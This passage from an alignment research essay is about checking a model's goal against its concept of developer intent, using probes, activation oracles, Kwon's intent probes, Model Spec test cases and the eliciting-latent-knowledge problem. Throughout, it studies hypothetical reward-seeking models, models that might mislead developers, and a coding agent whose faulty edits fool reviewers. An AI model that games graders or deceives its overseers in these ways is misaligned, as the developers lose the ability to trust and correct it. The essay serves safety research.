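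G and C can be treated as two pieces of evidence about what the developers want. In the invented example, the goal is right with probability 0.65 and the concept with probability 0.80. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong with probability 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.07. Even if they always made the same mistake when both were wrong, the goal would have a 0.88 chance of being right after a perfect tool reported a match. That chance would be closer to 1 if they usually made different mistakes. In the example it is only 0.80, because the probability of shared error is 0.15, more than twice what independence would allow. Developers can't assume independence when one training run produced both the goal and the concept.

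Medical imaging has a similar problem. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for disease around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the "correct" answers came from a person reading the same image as the AI. If a lesion doesn't show in the image, both will miss it and the study will count this as agreement. One family of commercial systems found 92.3% of the lesions that readers of the same images had found. In another study, the same family detected only 47.9% of the affected teeth that specialists identified from separate three-dimensional scans. Alkhattab and Bokhary offer this comparison as an illustration, since the two studies also differed in other ways.

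They note that hiding the AI's answer from the human reader wouldn't solve the problem, because the reader and the AI would still depend on the same image. Only a standard based on information the AI did not use would solve it. Similarly, having separate teams read the goal and the concept would not remove errors that training had put into both.

The direction of the bias depends on how the errors are related. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that an imperfect standard often makes a classifier look worse than it is if the two make independent errors, and better than it is if their errors are strongly correlated. The same pattern appears in the invented example. Out of 100 such models, a perfect tool would report a match for 75, although only 65 have the right goal. If the errors were independent, the same tool would report a match for between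 52 and 59.

Some conclusions hold despite this first kind of circularity because they don't require the goal and the concept to be independent. If the tool's result is correct, a match shows that the goal is right provided that the concept is, and a mismatch shows that at least one of them is wrong. But developers can't conclude from a match alone that the model pursues what they intend.

The second kind would remain even if training had given the model a perfect concept of intent. Alkhattab and Bokhary distinguish whether a standard is independent and accurate from whether it measures the right thing. A model may represent what its developers want, what its user wants, what the head of the company says and what a grader rewards. The talk similarly notes that a corrigible model's goal could point to any of these. It compares such models to a duckling that takes the first thing it sees to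 be its mother. This usually works, but it fails if a human raised the duckling.

Developers may not be able to find the right concept by its structure alone, without saying what they want. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) examines methods that look for a model's knowledge by searching its activations for something that behaves consistently when a statement is negated. A model's representation of someone else's beliefs can also pass such a test, and adding more consistency tests might not exclude it. The paper also argues against expecting so few of these representations that researchers could list them and choose, because language models can represent many things and representing other agents' beliefs would probably be useful to them. A concept of what the grader wants could likewise be just as consistent as a concept of what the developers want.

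The alternative is to use examples that people have labelled, but then the labels have to be right, even where the model knows more than the people. So the standard for the check can't come entirely from the model. Still, choosing a concept takes much less information than writing one out. With eight candidate concepts, three yes-or-no questions could in principle pick out one, if each question divided the remaining candidates in half and the developers answered correctly. But the useful questions are about cases where the candidates differ, such as an edit that would fool a careful reviewer, and these are often the cases that people find hardest to judge.

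Developers who can't tell which candidate concept represents their intent can still learn from comparing the model's goal with each one. If the goal differs from every candidate, and at least one candidate is accurate, the goal is wrong. If it agrees only with the concept of what the grader rewards, the developers have found a reward-seeker without settling which of the other concepts is their intent. If it agrees with several candidates in every case they examine, choosing between them doesn't matter in those cases, though it may in others.

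The examples that developers use to choose a concept are also evidence about their intent from outside the model, but developers can't use the same examples to test whether the chosen concept is accurate. If they pick the candidate that fits 50 of their own judgements, they would need to test it on other judgements that they had kept back.

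## Locating the model's concept of intent

To find where a model represents what people want, developers need situations that differ in what people want and in as little else as possible. For example, they might tell the coding agent either that a program processes the same file every night or that it processes whatever customers upload, and then ask, "Please make this program faster." Tuning the program to a single file would be sensible in the first situation but a failure in the second. If the agent understands this, its activations should reflect that difference.

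### Whose intent the examples capture

These remarks tell the agent what its user wants, which may not be what the people who built it want. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises how OpenAI divides the authority. OpenAI sets boundaries for its models, the companies that build applications on them give directions within those boundaries, and users direct the work within both. (OpenAI reserves the word "developers" for the companies that build applications, not for itself.)

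Developers and users want the same thing on most requests, so a concept that developers find using ordinary requests could represent either group's intent. To isolate their own intent, developers need examples in which it differs from the user's, such as one where a user wants the agent to save time by switching off a security check. The same problem arises where the grader rewards exactly what developers want, because the labels for what developers intend and what the grader rewards are then identical, and a probe trained on them could be detecting either.

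Developers also have to choose between stated and implied intent. "It has to be fast on any input" states a wish, whereas "customers upload all kinds of files" only implies it. Stated wishes are easier to label, but a method may detect the wording instead of the wish. Whoever labels an implied wish has to make the same inference as the model, and labelers may disagree about it. Most of what a coding agent knows about its developers' intent is probably implied, because the requests it receives rarely mention the developers.

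### Asking the model

The simplest method is to ask the model, as METR did when it asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention. Developers can do this without labels, but they need some to measure how often the model's answers are right.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, note that a model's explanation of a decision can be plausible and yet have no relationship to the computation that produced it. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes a way to measure how a hint influences a model's answer. Researchers gave a model questions with and without a hint and compared how likely it was to choose the hinted answer. They used the difference to label examples for a probe, which could then detect the hint's influence from a single run with the hint.

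Asking a model what its developers want is somewhat easier than asking about its own workings, because the question is about other people. But the model may answer with what sounds good, or deliberately mislead the developers. Even an honest answer is in words, so developers still have to find the corresponding activations before they can compare them with the model's internal goal.

Li and colleagues showed that training can make models better at explaining their own internals. They used existing interpretability methods to describe what parts of a network respond to, then fine-tuned models to give the same descriptions. A model generally learned to explain itself better than another model could explain it, even if the other model was more capable. To train a model to explain its concept of developer intent this way, researchers would need correct descriptions of the relevant parts of the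 network, so they would already have to have located some of those parts.

### Training a probe

A probe is trained on labeled examples. For the simplest kind of probe, researchers take the activations h at one place in the network and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for one label and negative for the other. The weights define a direction in activation space. When researchers write the examples themselves, labeling takes almost no extra work, because they decide what the user in each example wants.

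The direction may track something that only correlates with the label. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that early probes for truth failed on simple changes such as negated sentences, which suggests they had learned features that correlated with truth in their training data. A probe for the coding agent might similarly learn to detect any mention of customers.

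*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also revisits an older difficulty with probing. A probe sees the right answers during training, so it may learn to do the task itself instead of revealing what the model knows. Suppose the activations contain only plain facts, such as how many kinds of file the program receives. With enough labels, a sufficiently flexible probe could learn to predict from these facts what the developers would want, even if the model never did, and the concept of intent would then be in the probe. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and check that these can't fit randomly shuffled labels equally well.

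Probes for a related concept, whether a model believes it is being tested, can transfer badly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested several ready-made directions on four benchmarks. It scored each direction by how often it ranked a positive example above a negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. The median scores were between 0.45 and 0.56. One direction reached 0.931 on one benchmark but did worse than guessing on another. The best of the ten probes in the study had a median of 0.661.

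A probe's success also depends on where researchers read the activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built directions from 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task either as a test or as real use. Reading at the prompt's last token worked in the middle or later layers of five models. In a sixth, it worked only in the first few layers and was close to guessing in the rest. A probe for developer intent could therefore fail because researchers read the activations in the wrong place.

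### Training a second model to describe activations

A newer method replaces the probe with a decoder, a language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a decoder by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to read. They put an instruction such as "Be a pirate" before an ordinary question and recorded the model's activations. Another language model wrote questions and answers about the instruction. One answer, for example, was that the model's goal was to sail the Seven Seas. The decoder then learned to give these answers from the activations. Of the 16,732 training examples, 4,670 were about goals.

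In one demonstration, hidden instructions told a model to pretend to be Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The model's reply, a sentence about a codebreaker, would have fitted Alan Turing equally well. The decoder, using only activations from the user's message, correctly identified the persona's most famous discovery as information theory. Across such tests, the decoder scored 10.8 percentage points higher than GPT-4, which was given both the message and the reply.

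Later versions, called activation oracles, use much more data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained one on about a million examples, which took only 10 hours of GPU time for an 8-billion-parameter model. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) devoted 37.5% of an oracle's training data to modelling the user. A trained oracle can answer a new question, such as what the developers want in a given situation, without new labels.

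The labels an oracle was trained on limit what its answers mean. In Pan and colleagues' data, the model's "goal" is whatever the instruction told it to do, which is not necessarily what it pursues. An oracle trained mostly on questions about users might also answer a question about developers by describing the user.

Because an oracle is a language model, its answers about what developers want may come from the text of the request rather than from the model's activations. Pan and colleagues saw a version of this problem in which the decoder could read the words of the instruction from the activations, so they sometimes hid those activations during training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on some tasks the oracle's descriptions added nothing to what it could have learned from the original text. Developers could check for this by testing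 whether the oracle's answers about intent are equally good without the activations.

Oracles can also miss a concept or describe it too vaguely. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts, even though the activations can contain them. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites an evaluation on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. "The developers want a good solution" would be such an answer. One remedy is to sample several answers and keep only those that agree well enough, which Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) also explored in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. This removes random errors, but not mistakes that the oracle makes every time.

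### What Kwon found about users' intent

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that models represent what someone wants. Kwon, an independent researcher, studied 120 messages from people sharing something they had made. In half the messages the sender wanted recognition, and in the other half an evaluation. Each of 60 objects appeared in one message of each kind. The two messages about an object ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." They differed only in the opening remark, where the sender might express pride in the object or ask for blunt criticism.

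A probe read the activations just before the model began its reply. Kwon wrote each intent in eight phrasings, trained the probe on seven pairs of phrasings and tested it on the eighth. A classifier based only on which words a message contained scored 0.48, no better than guessing. On the model Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's accuracy rose from 0.74 at layer 6 to 1.00 at layer 24. In a deliberately flawed version where words revealed the answer, it was 1.00 at every layer Kwon tested. The gradual rise suggests that the model computes the intent over several layers.

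Kwon repeated the test with other models and made it harder in several ways:

| What the probe had to tell apart | Models | Words alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition or evaluation, stated | Six | 0.46–0.48 | 1.00 |
| The same, before fine-tuning | Two | About 0.5 | 0.99 |
| The same, with an explicit request in both kinds of message | Four | 0.69 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Recognition or evaluation, only implied | Six | 0.65 | 0.87–0.95 |
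| Sympathy or a solution, only implied | Six | 0.57 | 0.71–0.86 |

The result from before fine-tuning supports Carlsmith's argument that models learn human concepts in pretraining. In the original design, only one kind of message contained a request, so the probe might have learned only to detect requests. The third row addresses this possibility. In the fourth row, the sender says only what the object is for, such as a birthday present for their mother or an addition to their portfolio.

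Messages about presents are also warmer than messages about portfolios, so Kwon tested whether the probe was detecting only warmth. Probes trained on warm messages still distinguished the two intents in neutral ones, with an accuracy of 0.83 on Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.63 on Llama-3.1-8B. The probe evidently detected more than warmth, but the direction for intent changed with the context.

Qwen2.5-3B represented the sender's intent but didn't always act on it. When senders wanted recognition, only 65% of its replies respected this, and the rest offered feedback nobody had asked for. When Kwon steered the model with a direction for "wants recognition", the figure rose to 98%. Kwon scored the replies by looking for phrases that offered feedback. Three people, including Kwon, also judged a sample without knowing which replies were steered. By majority vote, their figures were 71% without steering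 and 100% with it.

### Why the best layer for reading did not work for steering

The probe was most accurate at layer 24, but steering with a direction from that layer failed. Kwon computed the direction by subtracting the average activations for one intent from the average for the other. This difference contains everything that tends to vary between the two groups, including the model's habit of offering feedback. Strengthening the direction often made the model offer more feedback.

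Kwon found a direction that worked by taking it from the probe's own weights and moving from layer 24 to layer 30. The probe's weights can give less importance to activations that vary widely among messages with the same intent. Kwon did not fully separate the effects of the two changes, but depth seems to matter. In a sweep through the layers, steering at layer 24 left the share of honoured requests at 0.67, while steering at layer 28 raised it to 1.00.

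Information can be easy to read at one layer even though the later layers that produce the reply make little use of it in that form. Kwon notes that this is common, even for features that models do act on, so it doesn't by itself show that Qwen2.5-3B wasn't using the intent.

The concept used for the check must be accurate, but it doesn't have to drive the model's behaviour. Layer 24 could therefore still be used as the standard, even though steering there failed.

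A direction that steers well may also have effects its label doesn't describe. When Kwon applied the same steering to replies to people who had asked for criticism, the share giving feedback fell from 0.77 to 0.07 on Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.68 to 0.42 on Llama-3.1-8B. Random directions of the same size had less effect than the learned one on the two models where Kwon compared them, so the drop did not come just from disturbing the model. For sympathy or a solution, though, random directions changed behaviour about as much as the learned one.

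Explicitly telling the model about the intent worked nearly as well as steering, raising the share of honoured requests to 0.93, but a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 0.45.

### How far Kwon's results reach

Kwon, the sole author, worked with open models. The largest had 32 billion weights and was used only for probing, not steering. Only three of the six models in the main study had a clear gap between representing the wish for recognition and honouring it. The other three already honoured it in at least 82% of their replies. Most of the messages came from templates, although a probe trained on them also correctly classified all 23 of Kwon's more natural messages.

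Each probe also chose between only two wishes, so its success doesn't show that the model has one general concept of what a person wants. The model could represent each kind of wish separately. To check a coding agent's goal, developers would need something that applied to any program the agent might write, and a direction separating praise from criticism would be useless for that.

The people in Kwon's messages are users, not developers. Kwon knows of no earlier work that treats a sender's goal as a direction that researchers can both read and steer, and there seems to be no published probe for developer intent. Kwon's design could be adapted to study developer intent. A pair of prompts could contain the same request from the same user and differ only in an earlier remark about what the model's developers want. The model would then have to apply the remark to the request, because the request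 alone would not contain the answer.

### When the concept is fuzzy

All three methods could also fail because the model has no precise concept to find. A model learns a representation only as accurately as its training requires. Its concept of developer intent might be clear for everyday cases but indefinite for unusual ones, such as a program that runs ten times faster by rounding its results differently. As the model learned more about such programs, the concept could develop in several ways, each consistent with the cases it already covered. One name for this difficulty is the pointer resolution problem. The developers have something that points to what they care about, but it doesn't point precisely enough to determine what that is.

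The model's concept of intent may not be in one place. Kwon's best layer for steering was about 57% of the way through one model and 85% through another. The weak transfer from warm to neutral messages in Llama-3.1-8B also suggests that a direction found in one context is only roughly right in another.

Wentworth's idea in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* of writing the target in the model's own "concept-language" answers part of this objection. The coding agent may have no single component for "what our developers mean by a faster program", but it may have concepts of running time, of the inputs customers send and of when two outputs count as the same, which developers could combine into the target. *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that specifying a target takes less effort the closer a model's concepts are to human ones.

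Nobody knows how to write reliably in such a language. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes a method that might help, in which a model describes a concept it has learned and researchers test the description by feeding it back into the model. If the description produced the same behaviour as the original concept, it could be used as vocabulary.

By writing the target themselves, the developers would also lose some of the advantage of using the model's own concept, which might contain things they had never put into words. A target built from parts would contain only what they thought to include and whatever detail came with those parts. They could have the model fill the gaps by including a part such as "what these people would want here", but that part would be as fuzzy as the original concept. Training the model further might sharpen the concept, but the developers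 would need a good specification of their intent to train it on. Wentworth also warned that a target could stop working if the model came to understand the world in different terms and handled the change badly.

### Testing a concept against published intentions

OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, is a public description of how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions well enough to handle situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. A model's concept of developer intent would also have to cover those situations, so the Model Spec is a natural source of test cases.

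Developers could turn a rule from the document into pairs of actions, one that they want and one that they don't, and check whether the candidate concept ranks them correctly. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly told otherwise. Suppose the coding agent could speed up its program by deleting files that other programs need. The concept should count this as unwanted whether or not the setting looks like a test. The prompt should leave out the rule, because otherwise a probe or an oracle might only detect its wording.

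Another passage that Mowshowitz quotes helps to separate similar concepts. OpenAI rejects models that follow instructions only literally, models that optimize for immediate approval, and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI applies the same approach to its own instructions, including those in the Spec.

Suppose the agent is instructed to keep a program's outputs the same, but predicts that the developers would, after some thought, accept a change that makes the program faster and introduces small rounding differences. A concept based on the literal instruction would rule out the change. A concept of immediate approval might favour making the change without mentioning the rounding, and a concept of what people would eventually decide might favour making it without asking. OpenAI's text supports raising the possibility and leaving the decision to people, so a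 concept that ranked this option highest would fit that text best.

A concept could score perfectly on rules the developers held out for testing and still be wrong in some cases. If it classified 60 out of 60 independent test cases correctly, its true error rate on similar cases could plausibly still be nearly 5%. The rate could be much higher on unusual cases, where a concept is most likely to be fuzzy.

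A model trained on the document may also reproduce its rules without being able to extend them to new cases. Tests should therefore include cases that the document doesn't mention but that people can decide using the reasons it gives. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) is useful here because Anthropic wrote the constitution to explain its intentions and the reasons behind them.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described, but that alone doesn't show that the models' concepts are wrong. The documents also change. Mowshowitz notes that the October revision let users override the rule about controlling side effects. A model trained before then could have an accurate concept of what OpenAI used to want, so developers would have to give it the new text before testing it against the new rule.

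A company may also want things that it doesn't want its model to pursue. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. The model's internal goal should therefore be checked against its concept of what OpenAI wants the model to do, rather than its concept of everything OpenAI hopes for.

Published documents leave many of the hard cases open. The revised Spec has five main values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz points out that these frequently conflict, and criticises many of the new examples because several considerations already settle their answers. Such examples make poor tests, because almost any reasonable concept of intent would pass them. A document for a general-purpose model also can't settle how much rounding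 is acceptable in a particular program. The developers have to decide such cases themselves, preferably before they see what the model's concept implies, so that it doesn't influence their answer.

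## Separating what developers want from what they would approve

To find a model's intent concept, developers eventually need people to judge which actions they wanted. People judge by what they can see, so their judgements can be mistaken. A model that has to predict these judgements would benefit from representing them, mistakes included, as well as what people want. A probe that fits the judgements may therefore have found the approval concept, which is the model's representation of what people would rate highly, whether or not they want it.

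The search for the intent concept has much the same structure as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what people can't check. Researchers have proposed many solutions to ELK, and most of the ways those solutions fail also apply to this search.

### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. An AI operates the building's machinery because it is too complicated for people to operate. The AI's predictor takes the current camera picture and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to such videos.

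Some actions produce a good video because they stop the thief, and others because the thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or put a screen in front of the camera. People can't tell these apart by watching the video. But the predictor must somehow represent the trick, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show.

The natural way to get at this knowledge is to attach a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers can train the reporter on simple cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training:

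- The direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

Christiano and colleagues make the difference precise by treating both the predictor and the human as Bayesian networks, sets of variables linked by arrows that show what depends on what. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The direct translator computes the human's variable from the predictor's by checking which points contain the diamond. The human simulator copies the actions and the video into the human's network and infers everything else as a human would. This also produces the right answers in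 training, and it doesn't require any wish to please or deceive people.

### Why labels favour the human simulator

In the simple cases, what happened matches what a person would believe, so the two reporters give identical answers and have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If the people who label the cases make a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it, and training penalises the direct translator for giving the correct answer.

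Christiano and colleagues think developers could make such mistakes very rare by penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is better, having an AI point out how people might be wrong, and rechecking the few examples that have an unusually large influence on the reporter. If 10,000 examples were enough for training, an error rate well below one in 10,000 might be tolerable. But even with perfect labels, the two kinds of reporter would only do equally well in training.

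Labels from better-informed people don't solve the problem either. Suppose the person who operates the vault plans the trick and also labels the case. A reporter that simulates an observer now does badly, because the observer would miss the trick, but one that simulates somebody who thinks of every trick a human could plan still does perfectly. Developers could then use AI assistants to teach the labellers new science, but a reporter that simulates people who know that science would fit the new labels and fail only when the AI used something even those people didn't know.

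In the extreme case, people would adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions. That model might contain nothing they recognise as a diamond, so they couldn't use it to answer the question. Christiano and colleagues call the resulting problem ontology identification, which means working out which parts of an unfamiliar model correspond to concepts people already use. They were very unsure how much of ELK's remaining difficulty it represents, suggesting anywhere from 5% to 50%.

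In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved formal versions of parts of this argument. In one of their examples, which is close to the coding agent, a model learns to say whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the model could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or whether the engineer would think it is. The two predictions differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

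The theorems are about agents that make the best possible decisions however their environment changes. If the evaluator's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every such agent ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and training doesn't favor any of the agents that perform equally well, it may produce either an honest agent or one that simulates the evaluator. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the model describe the world using the same variables, so their result holds even without the difficulty of ontology identification.

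The second theorem shows that training may go wrong, but not how often it will. It also leaves open a way to avoid this failure, because developers can prefer one reporter to another on grounds other than its answers. Most of the proposals that Christiano and his colleagues considered promising relied on such grounds. In 2021, he put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

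### From two reporters to two concepts

Suppose that the developers train a probe on the coding agent's activations as it considers various edits to a slow program. They label each edit by whether it does what they want. Four of the edits might be these:

| Edit | What it really does | Is it what the developers want? | Would they approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a better algorithm | Gives the same output in less time | Yes | Yes |
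| Copy the answers from the test file | Fails on all other inputs | No | No |
| Skip the step that saves the results | Produces nothing | No | No |
| Process text in a faster way | Corrupts a few unusual names, which tests and reviewers miss | No | Yes |

Of the first four edits, only the fourth can separate the two concepts. However, the developers would label it "yes" because they don't know about the names.

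To state the relation to ELK exactly, let f be the facts about what an edit does, and let b be what the reviewers believe it does after looking at the evidence. Let w be the rule by which the developers judge an edit once its effects are given. Then

intent = w(f) and approval = w(b).

The intent concept applies the developers' wishes, w, to f, which a direct translator would report, while the approval concept applies w to b, which a human simulator would report. The two concepts lead to the same verdict unless the reviewers are wrong about something relevant to w.

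People also give high ratings for reasons unrelated to what they want from the program, such as a confident explanation of the edit. Approval would then follow a different rule, a(b). Ordinary labels can expose that difference, because reviewers can ignore the presentation of an edit that plainly doesn't work and label it "no". This doesn't work for false beliefs that reviewers don't know they have, because they can't set those aside when labeling.

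Suppose reviewers label 1,000 edits and are fooled by three. A perfect probe for the approval concept agrees with all 1,000 labels, while a perfect probe for intent agrees with 997. Collecting ten times as many labels in the same way would only increase the difference to 30. If customers complain about the three edits and the developers correct the labels, the intent probe agrees with all 1,000 and the original approval probe with 997. But a perfect probe for what reviewers would say after hearing from customers also agrees with all 1,000.

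A simple probe has one advantage over a reporter, which can be a large network that learns to imitate human reasoning by itself. The probe can't do that, so it can find the approval concept only if the agent already has one. The agent probably does, because its training rewarded it for satisfying graders. We can learn little about this problem from Kwon's probe for what users want, because none of the senders of those messages had been deceived.

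Developers can also make cases like the fourth edit on purpose. An engineer writes a fast version with a hidden fault, reviewers who don't know about the fault approve it, and the developers use the engineer's label. Christiano and colleagues reject the equivalent strategy for the SmartVault because they want a method that works however capable the AI becomes. But developers checking a particular agent need to exclude only the rival concepts that this agent has, and it may well represent the opinions of ordinary reviewers without representing those of an imaginary engineer who thinks of everything. Planted faults would help much less once the agent could find faults that no engineer could plant.

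### Is intent harder to find than a hidden fact?

Christiano and colleagues work on a deliberately narrow version of ELK. It covers concrete questions about the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room, with answers that would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened. They exclude questions about what an AI is "trying" to do and put the question "How good are the consequences of action A?" well outside the scope.

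"Is this edit what the developers want?" is only partly a narrow question. Whether the edit corrupts names is narrow, but whether the developers would accept slightly different rounding depends on their wishes and may have no clear answer. A solution to narrow ELK would supply f but not w. In this respect, the intent concept looks harder to find than the location of a diamond.

There is also a case for the opposite view, that models do learn a human concept of what people want. Ontology identification is most worrying when an AI has learned something people have no words for, such as a weakness in memory chips that appears only under conditions that look harmless. But people have many words for what they want and often write about it, so Carlsmith's argument that models learn human concepts to predict human writing applies to wishes at least as well as to anything else.

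That writing includes cases where intent and approval differ. In a bug report, a team may explain that it accepted a change last month and has now discovered that the change corrupts files. In a novel, a man may be delighted with his adviser until he learns what the adviser did with his money. To predict what people write before and after such a discovery, a model has to keep track of both what they wanted and what they believed they were getting.

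Some evidence suggests that models distinguish between similar concepts. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), researchers trained one probe to identify true statements and another to identify statements that people of a past era believed. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, so the second probe had found something other than truth. This is encouraging, although the researchers warn that their truth probes may track how likely or coherent a statement sounds.

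But people can write only about deceptions that someone eventually discovered. From such writing, a model might learn what people would approve of if they knew everything that people usually find out. This concept would match developers' intent about the corrupted names if a customer was bound to notice them. It would differ from their intent on faults that nobody would ever notice, where developers most need the model's own knowledge.

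Both views can be right, because they concern different parts of the formula. The wishes w may be easy to find, since people can grasp them and they appear everywhere in text, even if the facts f include information that only the model has. The check may not require the developers to learn those facts. If the agent's goal and its intent concept both use the same internal representation of what an edit does, the developers need to know only whether the two rank edits in the same way. To tell whether the concept they are using represents what they want or what they would approve, they still need some cases in which reviewers were fooled and somebody else knew the truth.

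### Telling the concepts apart without labels

If their answers don't distinguish the two reporters, we might still be able to tell them apart by their structure. Christiano and colleagues considered adding a penalty to the loss for features that a human simulator should have and a direct translator shouldn't.

One idea is to penalise complexity. A human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a direct translator needs only a mapping from each human concept to the predictor's representation of it. But the predictor can grow without limit while the human model stays the same size. If the predictor represents the world in terms of atoms or something stranger, translating "diamond" could eventually require more complexity than simulating a person.

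Another idea is to penalise reporters that wait for the end of the predictor's computation. The predictor has to compute what happens to the diamond before it can compute what the camera shows, so a direct translator can answer earlier. The counterexample is a thief who first disables the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor can then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can compute whether the diamond is safe. Similarly, the coding agent may compute early on that an edit will get past the reviewers, and only later compute whether the edit is correct. Developers therefore can't assume that the earliest layer with a readable verdict contains the intent concept.

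In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the report, offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describe 197 proposals, of which 32 won between $5,000 and $20,000 each and 24 others won smaller awards, for a total of $274,000. All of the main proposals had counterexamples, but several suggest useful tests.

In one proposal, a thief makes a series of attempts, each time putting a screen in front of the camera more quickly. By the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody can see it happen. The direct translator's answers hardly change from the ninth attempt to the tenth, whereas the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Developers could make a similar series of edits in which a fault affects one input in ten, then one in a hundred, and so on. If a candidate concept's verdict flipped where the tests stopped catching the fault,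 the concept would probably be what developers would approve rather than what they want.

Small changes in a network's activations may correspond to large changes in the world, just as inserting "not" into a sentence can reverse its meaning. This counterexample defeats a training method that requires smooth answers everywhere. It is less of a problem for a test on edits that the developers wrote themselves, because they know how little the fault changed each time.

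A second proposal was to train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors. A direct translator might be the simplest reporter for the first predictor, and each later reporter would need only a small adjustment. This resembles the hope of finding the intent concept early in training and then following it. The Alignment Research Center replies that a predictor may develop an entirely new way of making predictions and use it only a little at first. Adding a human simulator for the new part may then be easier than learning to translate it, and the reporter would become part translator and part simulator. Similarly, a probe that once tracked what developers want could come to track what they would approve, but only for programs that the agent had learned to think about differently.

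A third group of proposals trains a model to imitate a series of increasingly careful judges, in the hope that it will extrapolate beyond them to true answers. The model might instead learn to imitate a judge who is better than any in training but can still be fooled. Telling the model which judge produced each label doesn't solve this, because the model may learn how the labels were produced and then behave unpredictably when told to imitate a judge who never produced any.

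*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a related approach, training a language model under several levels of oversight to draw out what the model has learned about an "ideal" evaluator. The same objection applies, since developers have no labels from an ideal evaluator to check the result against. The approach could still help find concepts. If the model represents several levels of oversight, developers could see which of its verdicts change from one level to the next, and so identify the cases that would fool a less careful evaluator.

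### Interpretations that make the labels true

Even a reporter that translates a model's internal states into English can translate them wrongly. It needs something like a dictionary, and many wrong dictionaries can pass training because training tests only whether the teacher's answers come out true. In the extreme case, Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation in which every sentence is true, and there are procedures for constructing one. A reporter could in principle work out what the teacher would say and then choose an interpretation of the network that makes it true.

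Suppose a model's activations are lists of 4,096 numbers and the developers have 1,000 labelled edits. A linear probe can fit any labels on those edits, even ones assigned by coin toss, unless the activations happen to line up in a special way. The same is true whenever the number of examples is at most one more than the number of dimensions. A perfect score on the training examples is therefore almost no evidence of what the probe's direction means.

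If a probe has been fitted to coin tosses, new examples reveal this at once because it can't predict the next toss. But if the same people label the new examples, a probe that has found the approval concept will still pass, because that concept predicts their new labels too. The developers need evidence about how the network acquired the direction and how it uses it. One suggestion is to train reporters on the work of interpretability experts, who examine how parts of a network behave as well as whether its answers are right. Such a reporter would copy the experts' mistakes, but its training would at least push it to take the network's structure into account. Another suggestion is to follow each concept from the point in training when it first appears.

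### Experiments on latent knowledge

The first well-known experiments were designed to work without human labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues pointed out that models trained to imitate people may copy their errors, and models trained for high ratings may produce errors that the raters can't detect. They looked for truth in the activations by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

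Their method, contrast-consistent search, gives the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". It then looks for a probe whose outputs p(yes) and p(no), both between 0 and 1, make this loss small:

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]².

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. The second is zero when either output is 0, which prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. On ten datasets, the method did better than asking the model.

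*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* showed that this method can pick out somebody else's beliefs instead of the truth. If the prompt mentions a character called Alice, a probe that outputs 1 for whatever Alice believes and 0 for the opposite also has zero loss. The same would be true of a probe that tracked the reviewers' approval instead of Alice's beliefs.

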